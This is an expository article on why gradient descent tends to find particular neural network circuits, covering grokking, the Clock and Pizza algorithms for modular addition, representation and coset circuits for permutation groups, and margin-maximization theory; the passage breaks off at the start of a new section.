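# Why gradient descent finds some neural network circuits more often than others

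## Circuits, random seeds and the tasks used to study them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For most tasks, a great many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, so two training runs with the same data, design and final accuracy can produce networks that compute their answers differently. Some mechanisms appear in run after run, while others that would work equally well appear rarely or never.

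Repeated training runs sometimes reach the same solution and sometimes produce networks that generalize very differently. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained small networks to combine permutations of five objects. Two internal solutions tied for the smallest that could do the task, and all 20 runs ended on the same one. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the random choices between runs. All 278 finished within 5% of one another on the training objective. They then taught each network a new kind of question about angles, using cities from the Americas or cities from elsewhere but never both at once. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from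 0.07 to 0.50, and only three networks reached 0.40.

A training procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Nobody can yet calculate it in general. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, Levine (2026) writes that researchers discover the selected mechanism after training rather than predict it beforehand.

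### Training, seeds and circuits

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network's outputs miss the correct answers on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps, each of which changes every weight in the direction that would reduce the loss. Most of the experiments below add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps offsetting that shrinkage. In its simplest form the update is w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw), where L is the loss, ∇L(w) its slope, η the step size and λ the strength of the decay.

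Training starts from random weights, called the initialization. A single number, the seed, fixes these weights and the other random choices of a run, mainly the order of the training examples. To test whether a lucky seed is simply a lucky set of starting weights, Yang and Park paired the initializations of ten runs with one another's data orders. They found that the luck came from the combination, since a run's original score predicted neither how its initialization would do with other orders nor how its order would do with other initializations.

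A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation. It consists of neurons or attention heads and the weights between them. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and an attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. A circuit's algorithm is the procedure it implements, described without reference to the neurons that implement it. Circuits that follow the same general approach but differ in their components form a circuit family.

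The choice of circuit matters because two circuits that agree on every training example can disagree on other inputs. An out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs unlike the training data, can tell them apart. Levine gives the standard example of a game-playing agent whose designers wanted it to fetch a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, and the agent learned to move right rather than to fetch the coin, which became clear once the coin was placed elsewhere.

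Small networks trained on algebraic tasks often visibly switch from one circuit to another. They first memorize their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. In the runs of Jeong and colleagues, every network fitted its whole training set by step 390, but the median run needed 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on held-out examples, and the slowest needed 160,500. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, analyzed one such network and divided its training into three overlapping phases. During memorization, the network stores the training answers, and the total size of its weights peaks. During circuit formation, a general mechanism grows alongside the stored answers while test accuracy barely changes. Test accuracy jumps in the last phase, cleanup, when the memorizing circuit fades. Since both circuits fit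 the training data, the loss alone puts little pressure on the network to remove either. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, because the general circuit produces the same answers with smaller weights. The long delay depends on the training set-up, however. When Jeong and colleagues updated the weights on small batches of examples instead of the full training set, memorization and generalization happened almost together.

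### Modular addition as rotation

The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. Modulo 7, the sum 3 + 6 = 9 becomes 2. The network receives two numbers a and b and scores every possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

Networks that grok this task commonly do it with angles. With modulus 7, for example, the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, and the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/7 and the whole number k is the frequency. At k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2. The network then scores each answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 when c is right and less than 1 otherwise.

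No part of the network has to handle angles as such. As Chughtai and colleagues describe it, the input weights hold the cosine and sine of each number's angle. The hidden neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine. The output weights hold cos(wc) and sin(wc), and a weighted sum gives the score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

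One frequency is enough to get every answer right, but only just. The table gives the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7 at each of the three available frequencies. (Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat 3, 2 and 1 in mirror image.)

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 added | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
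| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one. It is 0.38 with one frequency, 1.60 with two and 3.50 with all three. Doubling the strength of a single frequency would raise the margin only to 0.75, so the rest of the gain comes from cancellation. Answers 1 and 3 lie next to the right answer on the circle at frequency 1, but almost opposite it at frequency 3. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency can score low at another. Additional frequencies matter more as the modulus grows, because the margin from a single frequency shrinks. Modulo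 113, a common choice in this research, one frequency of the same strength leaves a margin of about 0.0015.

Trained networks combine frequencies by dividing them among neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up tuned to a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Any one neuron gives a noisy signal, but the errors cancel when the outputs of many neurons are combined.

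### Permutation groups

Modular addition is a poor test of whether gradient descent finds some circuits more often than others. When the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by k turns frequency 1 into frequency k, so on the full addition table no frequency is better than any other. A task using permutations is more revealing because the options available to the network differ in kind.

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them. The 120 such permutations form the group S5. (A group is a set of operations that one can chain together and undo; the numbers modulo 7 under addition are another example.) The network receives two permutations a and b and must output the single permutation ab that has the same effect as applying both. Unlike in modular addition, order matters. For example, swapping the objects in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 gives a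 different result from doing the swaps in reverse order. The full table has 14,400 pairs. Jeong and colleagues trained on a random 40% of them and tested on the other 8,640.

Representations play the role here that the circle plays in modular addition. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane, with one family of rotations for each frequency. Some representations split into smaller ones that act independently. Those that cannot be split are called irreducible representations, or irreps. Every representation of a finite group is a combination of its irreps, and S5 has seven of them.

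| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Dimension squared | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | No |
| Standard | 4 | 16 | Yes |
| Standard-times-sign | 4 | 16 | Yes |
| Five-dimensional (a) | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| Five-dimensional (b) | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 36 | Yes |

The trivial irrep assigns the number 1 to every permutation and carries no information. The sign irrep assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The standard irrep comes from writing each permutation as a 5-by-5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates. Shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates, so the direction in which all five are equal can be removed, leaving four dimensions. Standard-times-sign uses the same matrices but multiplies those of the odd permutations by −1. The squared dimensions of all the irreps add up to 120,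 the size of the group. Each squared dimension is also the number of dimensions that irrep takes up in a network's input weights, so a four-dimensional irrep accounts for 16 of 120 dimensions, or about 13%, of a random initialization.

A representation is faithful if it gives different elements different matrices. The sign irrep is far from faithful because it gives 60 of the 120 permutations one matrix and the other 60 another. A network that relied on it alone could at best guess among 60 candidates. *The Rank the Task Demands* (2026) records that the smallest faithful representation of S5 in real numbers has dimension 4. The two irreps of that dimension are the tied pair from the 20 runs of Jeong and colleagues. Modular addition has the same problem when the modulus is not prime. For example, modulo 6, frequency 2 puts 0 and 3 at the same point on the circle.

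Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group, given a faithful representation ρ:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into their matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For every candidate answer c, multiply by the matrix of c's inverse (the element that undoes c) and take the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

If c is the right answer, the matrix in the last step is the identity. The identity has a larger trace than any other matrix in the representation, so the right answer scores highest. When the matrices are rotations by an angle θ, the trace is 2cos θ and the procedure becomes the circle method for modular addition.

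The trace of the standard irrep, for example, is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. The right answer leaves all five in place and scores 4. The best wrong answers are off by a single swap, so they leave three in place and score 2, which makes the margin 2. The standard-times-sign irrep is the same size but has a margin of 3, because a single swap is odd and now scores −2, and the best wrong answers score only 1. Adding the sign irrep to the standard one also raises the margin to 3, even though the sign irrep is useless by itself.

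The network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed had learned that combination. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 119 were used for the standard irrep, 7 were used for the sign irrep, and 2 never fired. Deleting the product that the standard neurons compute raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, while deleting the sign product raised it only to 0.0009. This is good evidence that the network used the irreps and did not merely contain patterns that resemble them.

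The sign circuit is small enough to write out in full. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones by zero. Write s(a) for the sign of a. Then

ReLU(s(a)+s(b)) + ReLU(−s(a)−s(b)) − ReLU(s(a)−s(b)) − ReLU(s(b)−s(a)) = 2 s(a) s(b),

so four neurons are enough to multiply two signs. Chughtai and colleagues often found exactly four. The larger irreps need many more, and how networks carry out those multiplications in detail is harder to read off.

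### What training can select

A claim that training selects a circuit can mean three different things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

Training may determine which algorithm a network uses. The network could look up stored answers, add angles on a circle or use some other general method. Researchers still dispute whether all networks that generalize on these tasks use the same algorithm.

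The random seed may also determine which members of a circuit family a network learns, here the frequencies or irreps. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reports six transformers trained on addition modulo 113 from different seeds. Their five strongest frequencies varied from seed to seed, which is unsurprising because 56 frequencies allow about 3.8 million sets of five. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified form of training that each neuron settles on one irrep, and that in commutative groups a random start spreads the neurons evenly over the available irreps. The order of the training examples can also affect which frequencies a network learns. In a modular-arithmetic experiment in *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network trained on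 data in one fixed random order learned frequencies that reflected the pattern of that order.

On S5 the options are unequal, and the lopsided outcomes are harder to explain. Over 50 seeds, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard irrep more often than standard-times-sign, even though the standard irrep has a smaller margin. They distinguish two forms of universality, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks converge on similar mechanisms. Weak universality means that all runs use the same circuit family, and strong universality means that they also use the same members of that family. Levine poses the gap between the two as an open problem, which is to calculate the probability that training ends with each set of irreps, given the group, the network's width and the strength of the weight decay.

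Finally, training may select how many neurons carry the computation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) varied this number in networks trained on addition modulo 31, which kept using the same algorithm of adding angles on a circle. Sager and colleagues measured the outgoing weights of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. If a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is (Σa_j)²/Σa_j², which equals 256 when all neurons contribute equally and 1 when only one does. Ordinary training gave about 154. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the number rose to about 254 and test accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.976. A measure that also accounts for how active each neuron is showed a less even spread, rising from 34% to 81% of its maximum.

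Circuits spread over more neurons withstood the deletion of neurons better, while concentrated circuits adapted about twice as fast to subtraction. The number of neurons in a circuit depended much more on the training rule than on the seed. The frequencies in a modular-addition network, however, change with the seed even when the training rule stays fixed. An explanation that works for one kind of selection may therefore fail for another.

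Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why some circuits appear more often than others. The first is that only a handful of mechanisms respect the task's symmetries and can tell all its elements apart. The second is that training favors circuits that reach a given margin with small weights, since weight decay weakens the others. The third is that many more weight settings implement some circuits than others, so training should reach those circuits more often. The fourth is that the fastest-growing circuit may fit the data before its rivals have developed. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) supports this idea by proving that certain two-layer networks with tiny initial weights learn one irrep at a time. The fifth is path dependence, in which what a network learns early constrains what it can learn later, so the details and order of training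 shape the final mechanism.

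## The view that the task determines the algorithm

The simplest explanation for a recurring circuit is that few other circuits could solve the task. A network that answers correctly on pairs it has never seen cannot have memorized those answers, so it must compute them. If the task's structure leaves only one efficient way to do that, every successful run will end up using it, even when the weights look different from run to run. This reasoning supports the universality hypothesis introduced earlier. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the hypothesis matters for interpretability research because, if it holds, findings from small networks carry over to large ones. Otherwise, researchers will need automated methods that work on each large network directly.

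Group tasks are the best case for the hypothesis because their symmetries are so restrictive. In modular addition, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged. A network that treats all numbers alike needs functions that behave simply under such shifts. Sines and cosines do, because shifting the input only rotates each sine-cosine pair. Irreps play the same role in other groups. The networks in these experiments often learn the symmetry even though their design does not enforce it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that in many networks trained on S5, the score of a candidate answer c depends almost entirely on the single permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c is right.

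### Clock and Pizza

The first serious counterexample came from modular addition itself. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and reported that they learned two different algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle, but they combine the points for the two inputs differently.

The algorithm they call the Clock is the angle-adding method described earlier, which scores each answer by

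Clock: cos(w(a+b−c)).

Attention can multiply the sines and cosines of the two inputs because an attention head multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a midpoint somewhere inside the circle. The midpoint lies either at the angle w(a+b)/2 or directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum in both cases. ReLU neurons can approximate the doubling without multiplying anything, since they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The drawback is that two points on opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the center, where the signal is weak. The Pizza score therefore has an extra factor:

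Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

In the earlier example of 3 + 6 modulo 7, the two numbers are 154.3 degrees apart at frequency 1, so the correct answer scores only 0.22 under the Pizza formula, compared with 1 under the Clock formula. They are closer together at frequencies 2 and 3, where the correct answer scores 0.90 and 0.62 under the Pizza formula. Using several frequencies therefore has an additional benefit in a Pizza network, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually not opposite at the others. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the input weights of one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

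One of the two measures they used to tell the algorithms apart, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of small changes to the two inputs. Each input enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient for an embedding is the direction of change that would raise a given score fastest, and gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over many inputs and answers. It is 100% in a network that simply adds the embeddings, and multiplying them makes the gradients differ. A network with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, scored 99.37%, and one with ordinary learned attention scored 33.36%.

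Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answers' scores among input pairs with the same difference a−b, divided by the standard deviation of those scores over all pairs. The ratio is close to 0 in a Pizza network, where the difference largely determines the score, and close to 1 in a Clock network, where the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the learned-attention network.

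Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually, from constant to fully learned. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the Clock. In wider networks, the change from Pizza to Clock occurred at a higher proportion of learned attention. Some networks near the boundary may have used the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. The task was the same throughout, so it could not alone have determined which algorithm a network learned.

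Many networks fit neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31% had clearly circular embeddings, and among transformers with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study. Their cutoff for a circle was strict, so the networks that missed it may include some with imperfect circles and others that use a different method.

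It is also harder to tell a Clock from a Pizza by its scores than it looks from the two formulas. Sager and colleagues generated artificial scores from each formula and found that either one explains 81% of the variance in the other's scores, so a good fit to one formula is weak evidence against the other.

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found a network that seemed to be both a Clock and a Pizza. It had constant attention and averaged its inputs like a Pizza, yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its scores and the Pizza formula only 86%. The Clock formula fit better because each neuron had a weak second frequency, usually twice the main one. This frequency adds a multiple of −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) to the scores, which helps most where the Pizza signal vanishes. With x = w(a−b)/2, the unwanted Pizza factor |cos x| is roughly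 0.64 + 0.42 cos 2x, so the right amount of −cos 2x cancels most of its variation and leaves scores close to a Clock's. The same doubling appeared in about 84% of neurons across their other seeds. A network can therefore compute like a Pizza but produce scores like a Clock's, so distance irrelevance, which depends only on the scores, cannot show which method the network uses inside.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

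McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same, more abstract algorithm. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which a number can be identified by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

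This works only when the modulus has factors, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are neighbors on the circle at a particular frequency. The earlier table for 3 + 6 modulo 7 shows the idea. At frequency 1, the neighbors of the correct answer 2 are 1 and 3. At frequency 2 they are 5 and 6, and at frequency 3 they are 0 and 4. Each frequency narrows the answer to about three candidates, and only 2 is a candidate at all three frequencies.

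Few frequencies are needed because each new one rules out most of the remaining candidates. McCracken and colleagues proved a version of this for m frequencies drawn at random, each contributing a cosine of strength 1 to the score. Let n be the modulus. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for modulus 59, and 13 are enough for a modulus of one million. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth in transformers with constant or learned attention and in multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of neuron layers without attention.

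They also found that nearly all first-layer neurons follow one simple form. Before the ReLU, a neuron's value is close to

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R),

where the phases φ_L and φ_R set the values of a and b to which the neuron responds most strongly. In perceptrons with up to four layers, replacing the neurons with fitted waves of this kind left accuracy intact across a wide range of training settings. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a+b.

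These fits and frequency counts are the main evidence for the account. The finding that neurons respond to approximate cosets adds little, because every neuron that follows a wave would respond this way. A wave is positive over a run of neighboring points on its circle, and any such run counts as an approximate coset.

The number of frequencies a network learns also depends on its architecture, not only on the task. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learn all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. With trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer, they learn only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

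### A disc in both networks

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of network more directly, using the shape of their first-layer activity. The paper treats the values entering all the neurons tuned to one frequency as the coordinates of a point, with one point for each input pair. These points would form a circle if the first layer had already added the angles, since only a+b would matter, and a filled disc of midpoints if it averaged the inputs.

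They applied this to a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both produced a disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in each. A perceptron that received the sum of the two embeddings also produced a disc. Only a perceptron that received the embeddings concatenated produced a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which represents a on one circle and b on another. Four dimensions each explained about a quarter of its variance.

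Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain the two shapes with a theorem about phases. Suppose that every neuron in the group has the simple form above and that its two phases are equal, φ_L = φ_R = φ. Its value then expands to

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every neuron is a mixture of the same two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the group traces out a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons mix four separate numbers (the cosine and sine of each input's angle), and the group traces out a torus.

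The theorem assumes that each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, that the left and right phases follow the same distribution, and that the phases vary continuously from neuron to neuron. Assuming the same distribution is natural because a + b = b + a. Assuming that each neuron adds two waves excludes the Clock, because a function of a plus a function of b cannot contain the products that the Clock needs. The theorem therefore does not prove that training never finds a Clock, and the case against the Clock depends on how well a sum of two waves fits real neurons. The theorem also covers only phases that are exactly equal or fully varying, and trained networks can fall in between.

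Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of the four designs and recorded the input pair to which each neuron responded most strongly. This pair lies on the line a = b when the neuron's phases are equal. The pairs clustered on this line in perceptrons with added embeddings, stayed near it with some scatter in both kinds of transformer, and spread widely in perceptrons with concatenated embeddings. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed from each other by 0.02 to 0.03 and from the perceptrons with concatenated embeddings by 0.17 to 0.21.

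The two kinds of transformer do differ, however. With learned attention, some first-layer neurons also carry a wave in a+b, the Clock's signature. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two groups fairly well, with a distance of about 0.77 on the same scale, although individual networks overlapped. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe both designs as having Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later. Zhong and colleagues were thus right that attention changes the computation, but the evidence no longer supports two separate algorithms with a sharp boundary between them.

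### Representations or cosets

Researchers had a similar disagreement about permutation groups. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded that networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the one-dimensional sign irrep. In their account, the networks use cosets. A coset is the set of permutations produced by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation, such as the 24 permutations of S5 that move object 1 to position 5.

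One of their neurons tests whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to position 5. Suppose the permutation applied first moves object 1 to position j, and the second moves whatever is in position i to position 5. Object 1 ends up in position 5 only if i = j. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible positions i, and the same values with opposite signs to the positions j, so the two values sum to zero exactly when i = j. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires and counts as evidence against every answer that moves object 1 to position 5. A second neuron with reversed signs fires when the sum is negative. There are 25 pairs of object and position, and together they identify each permutation uniquely.

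More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most hardly varied within a coset at all. Deleting the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues also replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, so that a single neuron could respond to negative sums as well as positive ones. Without retraining, this reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

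Much of the earlier evidence that networks multiply matrices is equally consistent with networks using cosets. For the true product ab and a candidate c, the trace of abc⁻¹ in the standard irrep is one less than the number of objects that ab and c move to the same position. A network that counts these agreements produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices and takes a trace, so we can't tell from the scores which method a network uses.

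Wu and colleagues showed how the two accounts fit together. The matrices of the standard irrep act on four-dimensional space, and there is a set of five evenly spaced points in that space that every one of these matrices merely shuffles. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, where ρ stands for the irrep. Each neuron picks one point b for the left input x and one point b′ for the right input y, and it measures both along a direction u that the whole circuit shares. The value entering the ReLU is

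b·ρ(x)u − u·ρ(y)b′.

Since the matrices only move b among five points, the left half can take at most five values, one for each coset, and the same holds for the right half. Stander and colleagues saw this pattern. The values are also combinations of the entries of a single irrep's matrices, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues saw. Wu and colleagues proved that any function of one input with both properties must come from a ρ-set. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of points, or 5² = 25 for the standard irrep. So the networks use representations, but they never compute the matrix product as a separate step.

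To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. An explanation that misses something important gives a weak guarantee or none. They ran the program on 100 networks trained on S5. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. However, a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an account, because turning the account into a program can lose information.

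Many of the networks without a guarantee lacked some of the pairs of points or did not share a single direction u. Those without a shared direction had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a worse solution. Yet all 100 networks showed both the coset and irrep patterns. Two networks can therefore have the same patterns in their individual neurons without those neurons working together in the same way.

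### When two networks use the same algorithm

Whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but a description can also be so general that it fits any network that solves the task. Almost any network that solves modular addition combines partial information until one answer stands out, so we would learn nothing about training from finding that every network does this.

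More specific descriptions can fail, and some already have:

| Description of the networks for modular addition | Do trained networks agree? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer neurons follow waves of a single frequency | Nearly all those tested | An accurate network whose neurons fit no such waves |
| The number of frequencies grows with log n | Yes with trainable embeddings or several layers; no for the simplest perceptrons | Faster growth in networks with embeddings |
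| The first layer forms a disc | Mostly, except when the inputs are concatenated | A circle or torus in ordinary transformers |
| Different seeds use the same frequencies | No | Already refuted |

The first description is the strongest version of the view that has not been ruled out for modular addition. The obvious place to look for exceptions is among the noncircular networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside. An embedding that looks like a line could still feed neurons that follow waves, so its shape alone would not show that a network is an exception.

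McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on other groups will always learn coset circuits or approximate versions of them. They studied modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations, so most groups remain untested. A network that generalized on another group without such circuits would refute the conjecture, provided researchers had decided beforehand what counts as an approximate coset. The same difficulty arises in language models, where several circuit descriptions of one network can all be valid.

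### Which frequencies and irreps a run picks

Even if every network used the same algorithm, the task would not determine which frequencies each network used. With a prime modulus, all frequencies are equally good. In the theorem of McCracken and colleagues, the frequencies are chosen at random, and almost any sufficiently large selection works. In practice, most of the 151 networks studied by Yip and colleagues used three to five main frequencies, and across seeds these were spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

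The even spread that He and colleagues proved for commutative groups has the same source. In their simplified model of training, relabeling the nontrivial irreps changes neither the probability of a given random start nor the training equations, so the task's symmetry guarantees that the outcome varies from run to run.

Frequencies are not all equivalent when the modulus is composite. McCracken and colleagues found that, on addition modulo 66, all their network designs favored frequencies that share a factor with 66 and so produce exact cosets. But the preference was only partial, and networks often combined one such frequency with others that share no factor with 66.

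The gap is widest on S5, where any of the five faithful irreps could solve the task alone. Chughtai and colleagues found that which irreps were learned, how many, and in what order all varied with the seed and the training settings. But the irreps were not equally likely to be learned, as the 20 identical outcomes of Jeong and colleagues show, and symmetry cannot explain why one four-dimensional irrep is favored over the other. Wu and colleagues point to a difference in circuit size. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard irrep and ten for standard-times-sign, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

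## The view that training prefers the cheapest circuit

A circuit that needs 25 neurons will often need less total weight than one that needs 100. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, this difference may determine which of the two a network learns. More generally, many circuits fit the training data, and training may end with the one that reaches the largest margin for a given weight size. "Cheapest" here refers to the size of the weights, not the number of neurons. A circuit spread over many neurons can have as little total weight as one concentrated in a few if its individual weights are smaller.

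### Margin for a given weight size

A network's margin on a dataset is its smallest margin on any example. The size of its weights is their norm, usually the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Scaling up a network's weights can raise its margin. In many designs, multiplying every weight by s multiplies every score by s^ν, where ν is roughly the number of layers. A fair comparison therefore uses the normalized margin γ, which is the margin after the weights are rescaled to norm 1. At norm R, the network's margin is γR^ν. With ν = 3, for example, a circuit with γ = 1 reaches a margin of 8 at norm 2, while one with γ = 1/8 reaches the same margin only at norm 4.

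Once a network answers every training example correctly, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss, which shrinks roughly like e^(−margin). Training with weight decay then minimizes something close to

e^(−γR^ν) + λR².

At any norm R, a larger γ makes the first term smaller and leaves the second unchanged. With very weak weight decay, the network with the lowest total therefore has the largest possible γ. This describes the end of training. Early on, when all scores are close to zero, the loss depends on how far the right answer's score exceeds the average score.

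*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) works out what the networks with the largest normalized margin look like on group tasks. The networks it studies have one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input. For inputs a and b, a neuron computes (u(a) + v(b))² and adds w(c) times the result to the score of answer c. Squaring produces the product 2u(a)v(b), which the network needs to add angles.

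They measured weight size with the L2,3 norm, which takes the L2 norm of each neuron's weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and the cube of its L2 norm by eight, so replacing one large neuron with several small ones that have the same total output doesn't increase the L2,3 norm.

The proof for modular addition has three main steps:

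1. Every input pair plays the same role in the full addition table, so all pairs get equal weight. Comparing the right answer with the average wrong answer, instead of the best wrong one, turns the margin into a sum of separate contributions from the neurons.
2. A neuron's contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency. With a fixed weight budget, it pays to put everything into one frequency. A neuron that divides its budget evenly between two frequencies contributes only 2 × (1/2)^1.5 = 0.71 times as much.
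3. The neurons are combined so that all wrong answers tie, which makes the average wrong answer as good as the best one. The earlier table for 3 + 6 modulo 7 shows such a tie: with all three frequencies added, every wrong answer scores −0.50.

So in any network with the largest margin, every neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The theorem requires a prime modulus p greater than 2 and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for modulus 113. For permutations, Morwani and colleagues proved that each neuron uses a single irrep and that every irrep except the trivial one appears. On S5, this result requires at least 1,190 neurons. For some other groups, the network with the largest margin uses only some of the irreps.

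Networks of this design trained with a small L2,3 penalty approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency or irrep. In ReLU networks trained with an ordinary L2 penalty, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power in one frequency.

### Why most networks use only a few frequencies

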